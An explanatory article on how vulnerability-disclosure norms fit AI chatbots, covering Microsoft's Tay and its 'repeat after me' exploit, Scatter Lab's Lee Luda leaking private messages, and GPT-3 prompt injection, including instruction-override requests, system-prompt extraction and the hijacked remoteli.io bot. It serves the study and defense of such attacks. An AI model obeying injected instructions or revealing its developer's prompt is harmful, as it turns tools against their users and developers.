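# Early vulnerability disclosures in AI chatbots and how norms for reporting AI flaws developed

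## How software flaws are reported, and why chatbot flaws fit poorly

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling people about a weakness in a computer system so that someone can fix it before an attacker uses it. Security researchers and software companies have developed its norms over roughly forty years, mostly for programs that people write line by line. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. No programmer wrote the rules it uses to choose each piece. When outsiders found that they could get chatbots to insult people, reveal hidden instructions or follow commands planted in a web page, the existing procedure for reporting weaknesses only partly applied. The cases run from Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter chatbot of 2016, to June 2026, when a government order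 took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline.

### The path of an ordinary report

A researcher might discover that one kind of malformed image crashes a photo viewer that millions of people have installed, and that whoever made the image can use the crash to run a program on the victim's computer. This is a vulnerability in the usual sense, which is fairly broad. In *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, CERT/CC counts any condition or behavior that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". CERT/CC is the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports to all the vendors a vulnerability affects. It has done this work since its founding in 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*.

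The researcher first reports the problem to the vendor in private, preferably with a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the weakness is real. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives official advice on the next steps in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and cybersecurity centers in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The vendor should acknowledge the report within a set time, such as two to three business days, and keep such reports apart from customer support, where staff may overlook them. The vendor's staff then triage the report, which means they check that the weakness exists, judge how dangerous it is and decide how soon to deal with it. CERT/CC notes that some reports go no further because nobody can reproduce the problem from the description or because the vendor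 already knows about it.

If the report passes triage, programmers write a fix. For the photo viewer, this might be a few lines of code that check an image's dimensions before loading it. CISA advises vendors to let the researcher test the fix and to search the rest of the code for the same kind of mistake.

The vulnerability also gets an entry in CVE, the public catalog that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier, so that a hospital's security team and the vendor can be sure they mean the same flaw. According to *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), an identifier can go to a vulnerability in a product or a communication protocol, but not to a whole category of vulnerabilities or a configuration error. The entry can carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. CVSS calculates the score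 from the answers to standard questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the weakness over a network, whether the victim has to click on something, and how badly the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems would suffer.

Then the vendor and the researcher publish, and customers install the update. CERT/CC describes everyone involved as repeatedly asking what they should do with what they know and who else needs to know it. The process ends when they have nothing left to do and no one else to tell.

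### Secrecy, publication and the deadline

People have long disagreed about whether the researcher should wait for all this before publishing. Locksmiths argued in the nineteenth century over whether to keep the weaknesses of locks within the trade. In software, one camp favors full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a vulnerability as early as possible. Users who know about a vulnerability can protect themselves or stop using the program, and they can press a vendor that otherwise has little financial reason to fix it. The security writer Bruce Schneier called full disclosure "a damned good idea" in 2007 and argued that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security. Vendors have mostly preferred silence until they have a fix. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, criticized full disclosure in 2001 as "information anarchy". On this view, publishing the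 technical details greatly helps unskilled attackers and gives most users nothing they can act on.

Much of the disagreement is about whether somebody else has already found the same flaw, which the researcher usually can't check. Keeping the flaw secret protects users if nobody else knows about it, but mainly protects criminals if they have already found it. The two camps also disagree about how hard a vendor will work to fix a flaw that isn't public.

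Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. The period of silence in between is called an embargo. Without an end date, a vendor could delay forever, so many researchers announce a deadline at the start, most commonly 90 days. The best-known example is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including other companies' products. If the vendor releases a patch within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, though it may give a grace period to a vendor that can finish within another 14 days. The deadline is 7 days instead of 90 if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability. In July 2025, Project Zero began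 a trial in which it announces the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a vulnerability (Willis, 2025).

Ninety days is customary, but not everyone follows it. The Zero Day Initiative, another program that collects vulnerabilities, allows 120 days. The finders of Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, kept quiet for seven months. CISA recommends no specific length and leaves it to negotiation, but warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since others may find the same flaw and each extra person who knows about it could leak it. The agency also asks vendors not to bind researchers with non-disclosure agreements, not to fix flaws without disclosing them, and to offer safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing.

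Some vendors pay outsiders for valid reports through a bug bounty, a program whose scope lists the systems and kinds of flaw it accepts. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 40% ran a bug bounty. Another 16% had a policy for accepting reports without payment, and 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability. Companies in the last group may not comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which, according to CISA, requires every software supplier operating in the EU to maintain a disclosure policy.

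### One stream of text

Chatbots strain this system partly because the text they receive can come from several people. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses the example of a tool that helps recruiters sort job applications. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, telling the model to judge whether a CV meets the employer's requirements. When a recruiter asks about a candidate, the software retrieves that candidate's CV. The model then has text from the developer, the recruiter and the applicant, who have different interests.

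Before the model does anything, the software joins the three texts together. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a popular library of language models, the software converts a list of messages, each with a role such as "system" or "user", into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model works with. It often inserts special control tokens to mark where each message starts and which role it belongs to. The model processes the whole sequence, computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats.

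The control tokens that separate messages are part of the same sequence as the messages themselves, and the model learns from examples, imperfectly, to treat them as significant. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the input as "a single stream of text" divided into roles, and they found that models identify the source of a passage more by how it sounds than by its label. A model may therefore treat a sentence in a retrieved document as a user's command if it reads like one.

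Prompt injection resembles an older flaw called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into, for example, a website's search box, and a carelessly written site passes it to its database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the search term to the database separately, so that the database never runs the search term as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model has no internal boundary between data and instructions to enforce and only predicts the next token. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

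Later work supports him. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that turn instructions and data into the same kind of internal representation without enforcing any separation between them, as current chatbots do. The proof doesn't rule out prevention in a different architecture, or using the surrounding software to limit what a model can do when it mistakes data for instructions.

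### Four kinds of chatbot flaw

The recruiting tool can go wrong in at least four ways, and people who report chatbot problems often mix them up.

The chatbot can have an ordinary software bug. For example, the website might confuse two login sessions and show one employer the list of another employer's applicants. The language model isn't involved, so the usual reporting procedure works as well as it does for the photo viewer.

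A chatbot can be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In David C's example, an applicant hides a line in a CV telling an AI screening tool to approve the candidate for interview, and the tool does so. This is indirect prompt injection, because the applicant only writes text that the tool later reads. A person can also inject instructions directly by typing them into the chat.

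A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a model's maker has trained it to refuse to write insulting letters, and a recruiter finds a phrasing that gets it to write one anyway. Jailbreaks and prompt injection can overlap, because an attacker may plant a jailbreak inside a document, but they raise different questions for a vendor. Prompt injection turns a tool against its user, as it did with the recruiter in the CV case, while a jailbreak lets the user break the rules and get something the vendor meant to withhold.

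The fourth possibility is that the model leaks training data. A model asked for a sample CV might reproduce the real name and phone number of someone whose CV was on a web page in its training data. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and the person whose data leaks may not be a customer of the vendor or know that the chatbot exists.

### Where the ordinary procedure stops fitting

In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) asked in *Securing AI* how disclosure would have to change for machine learning, the wider family of programs that learn from data. Most of the examples in their paper, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, were image and face recognition systems. They expected fixes to be slow and partial, and many systems to remain vulnerable for as long as people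 used them. They also expected weaknesses to differ between users' copies of a system, and published attacks to be too unreliable to do much damage outside the laboratory. Their expectations about fixes have held up well for chatbots, but the other two need more qualification.

A malformed image crashes the photo viewer every time, but a chatbot usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a forbidden answer on the next. This complicates triage, which depends on reproducing the problem. If an attack works on 5% of attempts, each independent of the others, an employee who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing (0.95^10) and might reasonably close the report. An attacker who tries it a hundred times is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once. Repairs are hard to confirm for the same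 reason, since ten attempts in a row could fail by chance even if the flaw remained. Piao and colleagues counted five vendors that cite lack of reproducibility as a ground for turning reports away, including Meta, which excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

Lohn and Hoffman concluded from the high failure rates that proof-of-concept attacks on machine learning were more useful as warnings than as weapons. This was plausible for the attacks they had in mind. A pattern painted on a missile launcher to fool a recognition system has to work from every angle, because a single clear frame reveals the launcher. But someone attacking a chatbot can try many times and loses little by failing, so a low success rate is much less reassuring.

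The next difficulty is that there may be no discrete patch. No single line of code makes a language model follow instructions in a stranger's CV, so a vendor can't fix the problem by correcting one. It can retrain the model, add a filter or reword the system prompt, but each of these may reduce a problem without removing it. Lohn and Hoffman give an example from image recognition. The winning entry in a contest to make image classifiers resistant to deliberately altered pictures needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. They also mention a bug that affected GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. OpenAI left the bug in place because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

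Filters that block a known phrase do little, as David C points out, because an attacker can reword it in endless ways. Other defenses train models to give priority to trusted instructions or mark outside text as untrusted. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which reviews these defenses, finds that they reduce the risk of prompt injection but don't solve it. Changes to the ordinary software around the model are more reliable. If the recruiting tool can only suggest a score, and a person has to approve every interview, the hidden line in the CV can still skew the score but can no longer make the tool book an interview. A vendor can make that change by a deadline and announce it, but it fixes only one product, and the model can still mistake outside text for instructions.

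This undermines the 90-day deadline, which assumes that the vendor could finish a patch if it tried. When no patch is possible, publishing on day 90 may give attackers a working method that nobody can block, and CERT/CC warns in general terms that announcing a problem without a remedy can give adversaries the advantage. Keeping quiet is also risky, because people go on trusting the system with their mail and files. Lohn and Hoffman favored telling users. They argued that if the vendor can't remove the weakness, the people deciding whether to rely on the system need the warning, and disclosure should put more weight on ways to limit the damage. They noted that the British government did not disclose individual vulnerabilities in software it considered vulnerable by design, on the ground that fixing one would bring no security benefit. They thought that applying this reasoning to machine learning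 could leave many users unaware of the risk.

A single chatbot flaw may also affect many vendors at once. Ordinary software has this problem when many products contain the same component, but that component normally has a maintainer who can write one fix for everybody. Rival chatbots can share a weakness without sharing any code, because their makers built and trained them in similar ways, and then there is no common maintainer. Each vendor needs its own report and will respond at its own speed. If every party talks to every other, 5 parties need 10 lines of communication and 20 parties need 190, and any of the 20 can leak. In an early case, before chatbots were common, a team led by Nicholas Boucher told several makers of commercial language software that invisible characters in a text could disrupt their systems. According to Piao and colleagues, the team got little response, and most of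 the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

Lohn and Hoffman had expected something closer to the reverse, reasoning that a phone's face recognition adapts to its owner, so a trick that fools one phone might fail on the next. This partly applies to chatbots, because each business adds its own system prompt and tools, and an attack on one company's assistant may not work on another's. But very large numbers of people use the same few underlying models, and a weakness in one model reaches everyone who uses it. When a flaw involves many vendors, a coordinator traditionally manages the disclosure, and CERT/CC now does this for AI as well. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes how its experts review AI reports on VINCE, the center's platform for vulnerability cases, and where warranted arrange disclosure with the affected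 developers, vendors and integrators.

What counts as wrong behavior for a chatbot depends on a policy. In a sense this is true of all software, and CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability mentions policy. But almost everyone agrees that a photo viewer shouldn't run a stranger's program. Each vendor decides whether its chatbot should write an insulting letter, and their decisions differ. The travel site Skyscanner excludes some reports as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Google says it rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only "a user's own session". Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, 10 of the 14 that took a position on prompt injection accepted reports of it, while only 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them.

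Piao and colleagues also present a case against treating AI vulnerabilities as special. In this view, the result matters more than the mechanism, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it went through a database or a language model. The argument works well for a prompt injection that exposes somebody's files, which a vendor can triage and score like any other leak. It works much less well for the insulting letter, where no data leaks and no system breaks, so the CVSS questions about confidentiality, integrity and availability barely apply. Researchers who want a reporting system to cover such cases tend to use the wider term "flaw" for any behavior that breaks an AI system's stated or implied safety, security or use policy, whether or not an attacker is involved.

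## Tay (2016) and Lee Luda (2021): failures exposed by users in public

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman, on March 23, 2016. People could chat with it on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Tay predated the large language models behind today's chatbots, and Microsoft said little about how it worked. The company's research division and Bing search team built it from public data, with some help from improvisational comedians, and advertised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan without serious problems, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*.

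Within hours, Twitter users had gotten Tay to praise Hitler, deny the Holocaust and abuse women. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) recounts that Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets. Microsoft took Tay offline on March 24, after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. Tay came back briefly on March 30 and flooded Twitter with messages before its account went private. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft said it had accidentally put Tay back online during testing.

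Microsoft's explanation changed over the first three days. It first described the offensive replies as a side effect of learning, saying "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", according to The Forward's *Microsoft’s A.I. Twitter Robot Praises Hitler, Endorses Trump, Denies Holocaust*. On Thursday a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized in a blog post, "Learning from Tay's introduction". Microsoft now said that a coordinated attack had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Lee wrote that Microsoft had tested Tay under many conditions but had made a "critical oversight" about this attack, though he didn't say what it had overlooked.

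### What the vulnerability was

Outsiders have proposed three explanations for Tay's offensive tweets: a function that made it repeat what people told it, the way it learned from users, and a lack of filters. Each problem would need a different fix. An engineer could remove a repeat function quickly, like an ordinary software bug. If users had corrupted what Tay learned, Microsoft would have had to find and remove the bad material and change how Tay learned from strangers. A filter would have to cover a very large number of ways to be offensive.

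Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, reconstructed the day of Tay's launch on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first thread about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, began at 11:00. For almost six hours the board's users baited Tay more or less at random and, by Thomas's reading, did not change how it behaved. At about 16:50, a Twitter user accidentally discovered an undocumented function. If someone wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever they wrote next. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan, with proof that they worked.

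Davi Ottenheimer, a security researcher, had noticed the function before Thomas did. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, he writes that he analyzed tens of thousands of tweets and that the offensive ones were almost always text that users had told Tay to repeat. Users then shared screenshots that left out the instruction, so Tay seemed to have come up with the remarks itself. Ottenheimer gives no exact count and describes the sample he published as small and non-random. But The Verge, a technology news site, also searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written.

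Not all of Tay's offensive tweets came from its repeat function. Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* attributes some of the most offensive ones to Tay's own text generation. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses another exchange, in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay answered that "it was made up". Thomas thought the Gervais reply was an ordinary mistake by a program that had drawn on a large body of text and joined related words incorrectly, which would mean the material was in Tay before any troll wrote to it.

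The most common account is still that users taught Tay to be racist. BuzzFeed News described the repeat game as a way of feeding Tay hate speech until it produced hate speech on its own. That would make the case an example of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from. Thomas also wrote at first that Tay had absorbed the dictated phrases and reused them in later conversations, but he withdrew the claim after looking for examples and finding none.

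MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, takes the opposite view in ATLAS, its public catalog of attacks on AI systems. According to MITRE, attackers used the repeat function to skew Tay's data, and Tay then used the offensive language unprompted with innocent users. Thomas had searched for examples of this, and none of the four steps in MITRE's description includes one. MITRE may have had better information than he did. The catalog grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a joint project of Microsoft, MITRE and other organizations that Microsoft announced in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay for the matrix, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. Still, an unprompted tweet that reused a phrase someone had dictated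 earlier would be fairly easy to show, and nobody seems to have published one.

Fortune reported on March 24 that Microsoft had apparently not put automatic filters on specific terms, but sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay did have some filters for vulgarity. Tay also gave nearly identical replies to anyone who asked about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, which suggests that somebody had written a rule for that topic. BuzzFeed News reproduced an exchange in which a user tried to get an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay, and Tay replied that it didn't comment on such issues. The user then started the repeat game and got the remark.

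Tay had at least some safeguards, but its repeat function seems to have bypassed them. The public evidence best supports this explanation for most of the worst tweets. A smaller number came from Tay's own text generation, which Microsoft had not filtered well enough. The evidence that Tay learned racism from its users that day is weak.

In a follow-up post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas argued that the function was left over from ALICE, a free chatbot library whose rules date from around 2001. He had found rules for similar phrases in a copy of the library. But when he tried "repeat after me" on a public ALICE chatbot, it answered with three dots, and only the phrase "repeat this" made it repeat him. ALICE is therefore a plausible source, but the evidence is far from conclusive. Thomas also acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code or Microsoft's test results and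 might be wrong.

Microsoft could have settled the matter by publishing what it found, as vendors ordinarily do at the end of a disclosure, but it only apologized and promised to keep Tay offline until it could "better anticipate malicious intent". The promise suggests that Microsoft didn't think deleting one function would be enough, though it may have kept Tay offline simply out of embarrassment. In 2023 it kept another troubled chatbot, Bing Chat, running while it made changes. Without a technical account from Microsoft, others have had to classify the Tay case themselves. In July 2026, Israel's Institute for National Security Studies still listed Tay among its representative real-world cases of data poisoning (INSS, 2026).

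### Lee Luda and the private messages

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, released a chatbot called Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) on December 23, 2020. It ran on Facebook Messenger in the persona of a 20-year-old college student, and more than 750,000 people used it within three weeks. Users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, and Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021. Tay had also been withdrawn over offensive remarks, but the source of Luda's sentences turned out to be a bigger problem than the remarks themselves.

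Scatter Lab also ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analyzed the emotions in chats that users submitted from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab trained Luda's model on these chats, about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. The company also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a response database. When someone wrote to Luda, the software replied with one of these messages.

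A reply from Luda could therefore be a sentence that a real woman had written to a friend or boyfriend, including any personal details in it. Scatter Lab had designed Luda to send people's private messages to strangers, whereas a language model may leak training data by accident. The other person in each original conversation may never have used either app.

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, opened an investigation on January 12, 2021, after media reports. The next day, civic groups publicly urged it to punish Scatter Lab and called for binding rules so that AI ethics would not depend on companies' goodwill, Asia Economy reported. On April 28, the commission announced that it had found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. The total consisted of a surcharge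 of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). It was the first time the commission had penalized an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data.

The main legal ground was consent. The terms people accepted when logging in to the two apps mentioned "new service development" as a use for their data. The commission held that nobody could have guessed from this phrase that their private chats would be used in a chatbot, so Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose it collected them for. In a Korean-language note of May 2021, the law firm Shin & Kim identified a further ground, which was that Scatter Lab had shared the messages in the response database without pseudonymizing them.

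The commission also found wider failures in how the company handled data, which Jo lists in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Scatter Lab had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 across its three services without their guardians' consent. It had processed information about people's sex lives without asking for separate consent, and it had kept the data of people who had closed their accounts. In October 2019, more than a year before Luda launched, it had also posted AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where they stayed until January 2021. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 locations, as well as people's gender and relationships.

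Yoon Jong-in, the commission's chairman, said that even the experts it consulted disagreed about the decision and that the debate had been unusually intense. The penalty was small, at about 15 US cents for each person whose messages Scatter Lab had used. It made up roughly 1% of the 9.1 billion won in penalties that the commission imposed in 2021, based on the yearly totals in Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. Scatter Lab accepted the decision, said it felt "a heavy sense of social responsibility" and promised to restrict its services for children under 14. The commission used a stronger remedy in January 2025, when it ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a credit-related scoring model built on personal information that Alipay had received without consent, according to PIPC (2025).

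The public learned much more from the regulator's finding than from Microsoft's apology. Luda's users could read its remarks but couldn't see the messages it drew on, and only an official investigation revealed that there were 9.4 billion of them. All the violations the commission found concerned personal data, not the abusive remarks. Scatter Lab faced only bad publicity for what Luda said about minorities, as Microsoft had for Tay's remarks.

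### No record of a private report

There is no public record, in the companies' statements or the press coverage, of anyone privately reporting either problem before it became public. Someone may have contacted either company without that becoming known.

Only about five minutes passed between the discovery of Tay's repeat function and the instructions on 4chan, which left hardly any time for a private report. Tay replied in public on Twitter, so testing the function there also published the result, although a careful tester could have used direct messages. Like a full disclosure, the 4chan post contained steps to follow and a proof of concept, but it went to people who wanted to use the flaw, and nobody warned Microsoft. Thomas and Ottenheimer also published their analyses openly, but Tay was offline by then, so their posts gave attackers nothing to use.

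The people Tay insulted had no obvious place to report it either. Zoe Quinn, a game developer and a frequent target of Gamergate, posted a screenshot of Tay insulting her at another user's prompting. She wrote that designers had failed if they didn't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. The general risk was already known. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes earlier bots that users had corrupted, including one from a 2014 game called Bot or Not?, in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person.

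Public exposure got both chatbots switched off, Tay within a day and Luda within weeks. Supporters of full disclosure count on this kind of pressure, but it worked less well for the leaked data. Taking Luda offline stopped it from sending more private messages, but couldn't retrieve the ones it had already sent or any copies people had made of the files on GitHub. A private report about those files would have been routine for Scatter Lab to handle, since the company could have deleted them the same day without changing the model.

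## Prompt injection in GPT-3 (2022): one private report and one public post

OpenAI, unlike Microsoft and Scatter Lab, got a private warning. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI sold access to before ChatGPT existed, was vulnerable to the simplest form of prompt injection. Preamble, a small AI security company in Pittsburgh, emailed OpenAI about the flaw on May 3, 2022. In September, a data scientist, Riley Goodside, posted examples of it on Twitter.

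### A translator that takes orders from the text

Developers paid to use GPT-3 through an API, which let their programs send text to the model and get its continuation back. The British programmer Simon Willison explained in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), that building an app this way mostly meant joining pieces of text. To make a translator, a developer could write a one-line instruction to translate English to Spanish and have the program paste the customer's text underneath. Willison tried this with a sentence about a dog that protects the living room from chickens, and GPT-3 translated it.

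In Goodside's first example, the text submitted for translation was a request to forget the translation and print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt, where a human translator would have translated the request. Goodside then rewrote the developer's instruction to warn the model that the text might contain tricks and tell it to keep translating, but GPT-3 still answered "Haha pwned!!"

The only harm here is that a prankster gets a useless translation. But Willison found that a similar request made GPT-3 reveal the developer's instructions, which he expected some startups to treat as their most valuable secret. The harm could also be greater in an app that sorts or filters other people's text, because the writers could choose how their text was labeled.

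### Preamble's report and its patent

Preamble sells tools for securing AI systems, and most of what the public knows about its report comes from the company itself. Its chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, writes in *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that the team was testing GPT-3 in early May 2022 when it found that a plain request could override all the instructions the team had set. In one test, the team gave the model a list of sentences labeled true or false and added a request to label a sentence about a banana false. McHugh was thinking of social media companies, which already used AI to classify content, and of armed forces, which might start to do so. He says the company kept its methods private because the attack was so simple and worked so well.

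The timeline in Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) starts with the email of May 3, which Preamble says OpenAI confirmed receiving within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples on May 4 and suggestions for reducing the risk on May 19. The timeline includes no further reply from OpenAI and no agreed publication date.

Preamble also filed a provisional patent application, "Mitigation for Command Injection in GPT", on May 4, the day after its first email, and a second on May 12. The later patent, *Mitigation for prompt injection in A.I. models capable of accepting text input*, claims priority from both. The proposed defense encodes trusted and untrusted instructions in two incompatible sets of tokens and trains the system to remove the untrusted ones. A customer who typed the same words as the developer would therefore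 produce different tokens. This is a more serious idea than adding a warning to the prompt, but the system would still have to learn which instructions to remove, and it could make mistakes.

### What the preprint measured

Preamble's staff disclosed the attack before September 22, the date the company gives for its "declassification." *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2022), a preprint submitted on September 5, about a week before Goodside's post, describes the attack and prints the pattern of the injected sentence in full. It also mentions that its authors had reported the flaw to OpenAI. Seven of the eight authors worked at Preamble, which funded the study.

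Branch and colleagues wrote 40 prompts that asked a model to classify something. They recorded each answer, added a sentence telling the model to choose an unrelated label, and checked by hand whether the answer had changed in meaning. For GPT-3, they show only a screenshot of one case, in which the false label was nearly 14 percentage points more likely than the true one. They give success rates only for three smaller models from the same family: BERT (17 of 40 prompts, or 42.5%), RoBERTa (27 of 40, or 67.5%) and ALBERT (also 27 of 40).

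These figures are weak evidence of prompt injection. BERT and its relatives guess a missing word in a passage, and nobody had trained the versions in this study to follow instructions. The paper also counts any meaningful change of answer as a success, even if the model didn't give the label requested in the injected sentence. An extra sentence next to the gap may have been enough to change some answers. Adding a harmless sentence of similar length would have tested this, but the paper describes no such control. McHugh's own later explanation also fits badly with the BERT results, because he argues that prompt injection became possible only when OpenAI trained its models to obey users, starting with the InstructGPT models of January 2022.

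The paper also compared the models' output before and after the attack using standard measures of text similarity, to see whether an automatic quality check would detect the damage. On BLEU, which counts overlapping runs of words and gives identical texts a score of 1, all three models scored above 0.98. One wrong label barely changes the score of a long passage, so a developer relying on such a check would have missed the attack.

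### Goodside's post and the comparison with SQL

Goodside's examples spread much faster than the preprint. Willison dates them to September 11 and The Decoder, a technology news site, dates them to September 12; the difference is probably due to time zones. On September 12 Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, and argued that the flaw was a security problem and not just a curiosity. By September 16 Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) had explained the flaw to hobbyist engineers, also by comparing it to SQL injection.

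The comparison with SQL injection holds for the cause of the flaw. The translation app joins a developer's instruction and a user's text in one string, just as a carelessly written website joins its database commands and a visitor's input. In Willison's example, a visitor enters a user name that contains a command to delete the table of users, and the database runs it.

Databases are protected by separating instructions from data, but this protection didn't carry over to GPT-3. Willison hoped that OpenAI could offer one slot for instructions and another for data. Niel Thiart pointed out to him that a GPT-3 model for editing text already had two such slots, and that injections in the second one still worked. Separate slots in the interface don't help if the model can still mistake data for instructions. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his post saying that his proposal looked extremely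 difficult, and perhaps impossible, given how language models were then built.

People tried other fixes within days, but none worked. Goodside suggested putting the customer's text in quotation marks inside a fixed format, which looked promising until Brian Mastenbrook found a way to bypass it. Others suggested using a second AI model to check for attacks, but Marco Buono showed that the attacker's text could also target the second model and make it report that no attack had occurred.

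On September 16, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable defense against prompt injection. He quoted a programmer known as glyph, who argued that defenses against SQL injection correct syntax errors, but a prompt injection contains no error to correct. Willison considered a filter that stopped 99% of attacks inadequate because somebody would eventually find an attack that got through. He also expected developers to have to redo their defenses for every new model version, since it might interpret prompts differently.

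David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, later called the comparison to SQL injection dangerous, because experienced web developers who hear "injection" may expect a complete fix. He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that has more privileges than the attacker and can be tricked into using them on the attacker's behalf. He adds that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, became rare only after about a decade of breaches.

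### The remote-work bot

The first well-known prompt injection attack targeted a Twitter bot belonging to remoteli.io, a site that promotes remote jobs. According to Willison, a recruitment startup released the bot on September 15, three days after he named the flaw. The bot used GPT-3 to reply publicly to anyone who mentioned remote work, so any Twitter user could send text to the model and have its answer appear under the company's name.

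Users quickly took over the bot. Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot* describes how they got it to draw pictures with text characters and accept responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Asked to threaten the president, it replied, "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". It also accused a US senator of being a serial killer. Another user extracted its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude toward remote work and to write as "we".

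As with Tay's repeat function, each successful attack publicly showed others how to do it. Attackers needed no programming skill and could adapt what they had just seen work. The bot could only post tweets, so the damage was mostly embarrassment, although a false accusation against a real person is more serious. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Gizmodo's request for comment.

### What the silence achieved

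Preamble's email warning went only to OpenAI, as far as the public record shows. It didn't reach the developers who were pasting strangers' text into prompts, though they were best placed to limit the damage. OpenAI had no patch to give them, but a developer who knew about the flaw could have kept a bot from posting unreviewed replies. OpenAI could have warned its customers in general terms without publishing a working example, but there is no public sign that it did.

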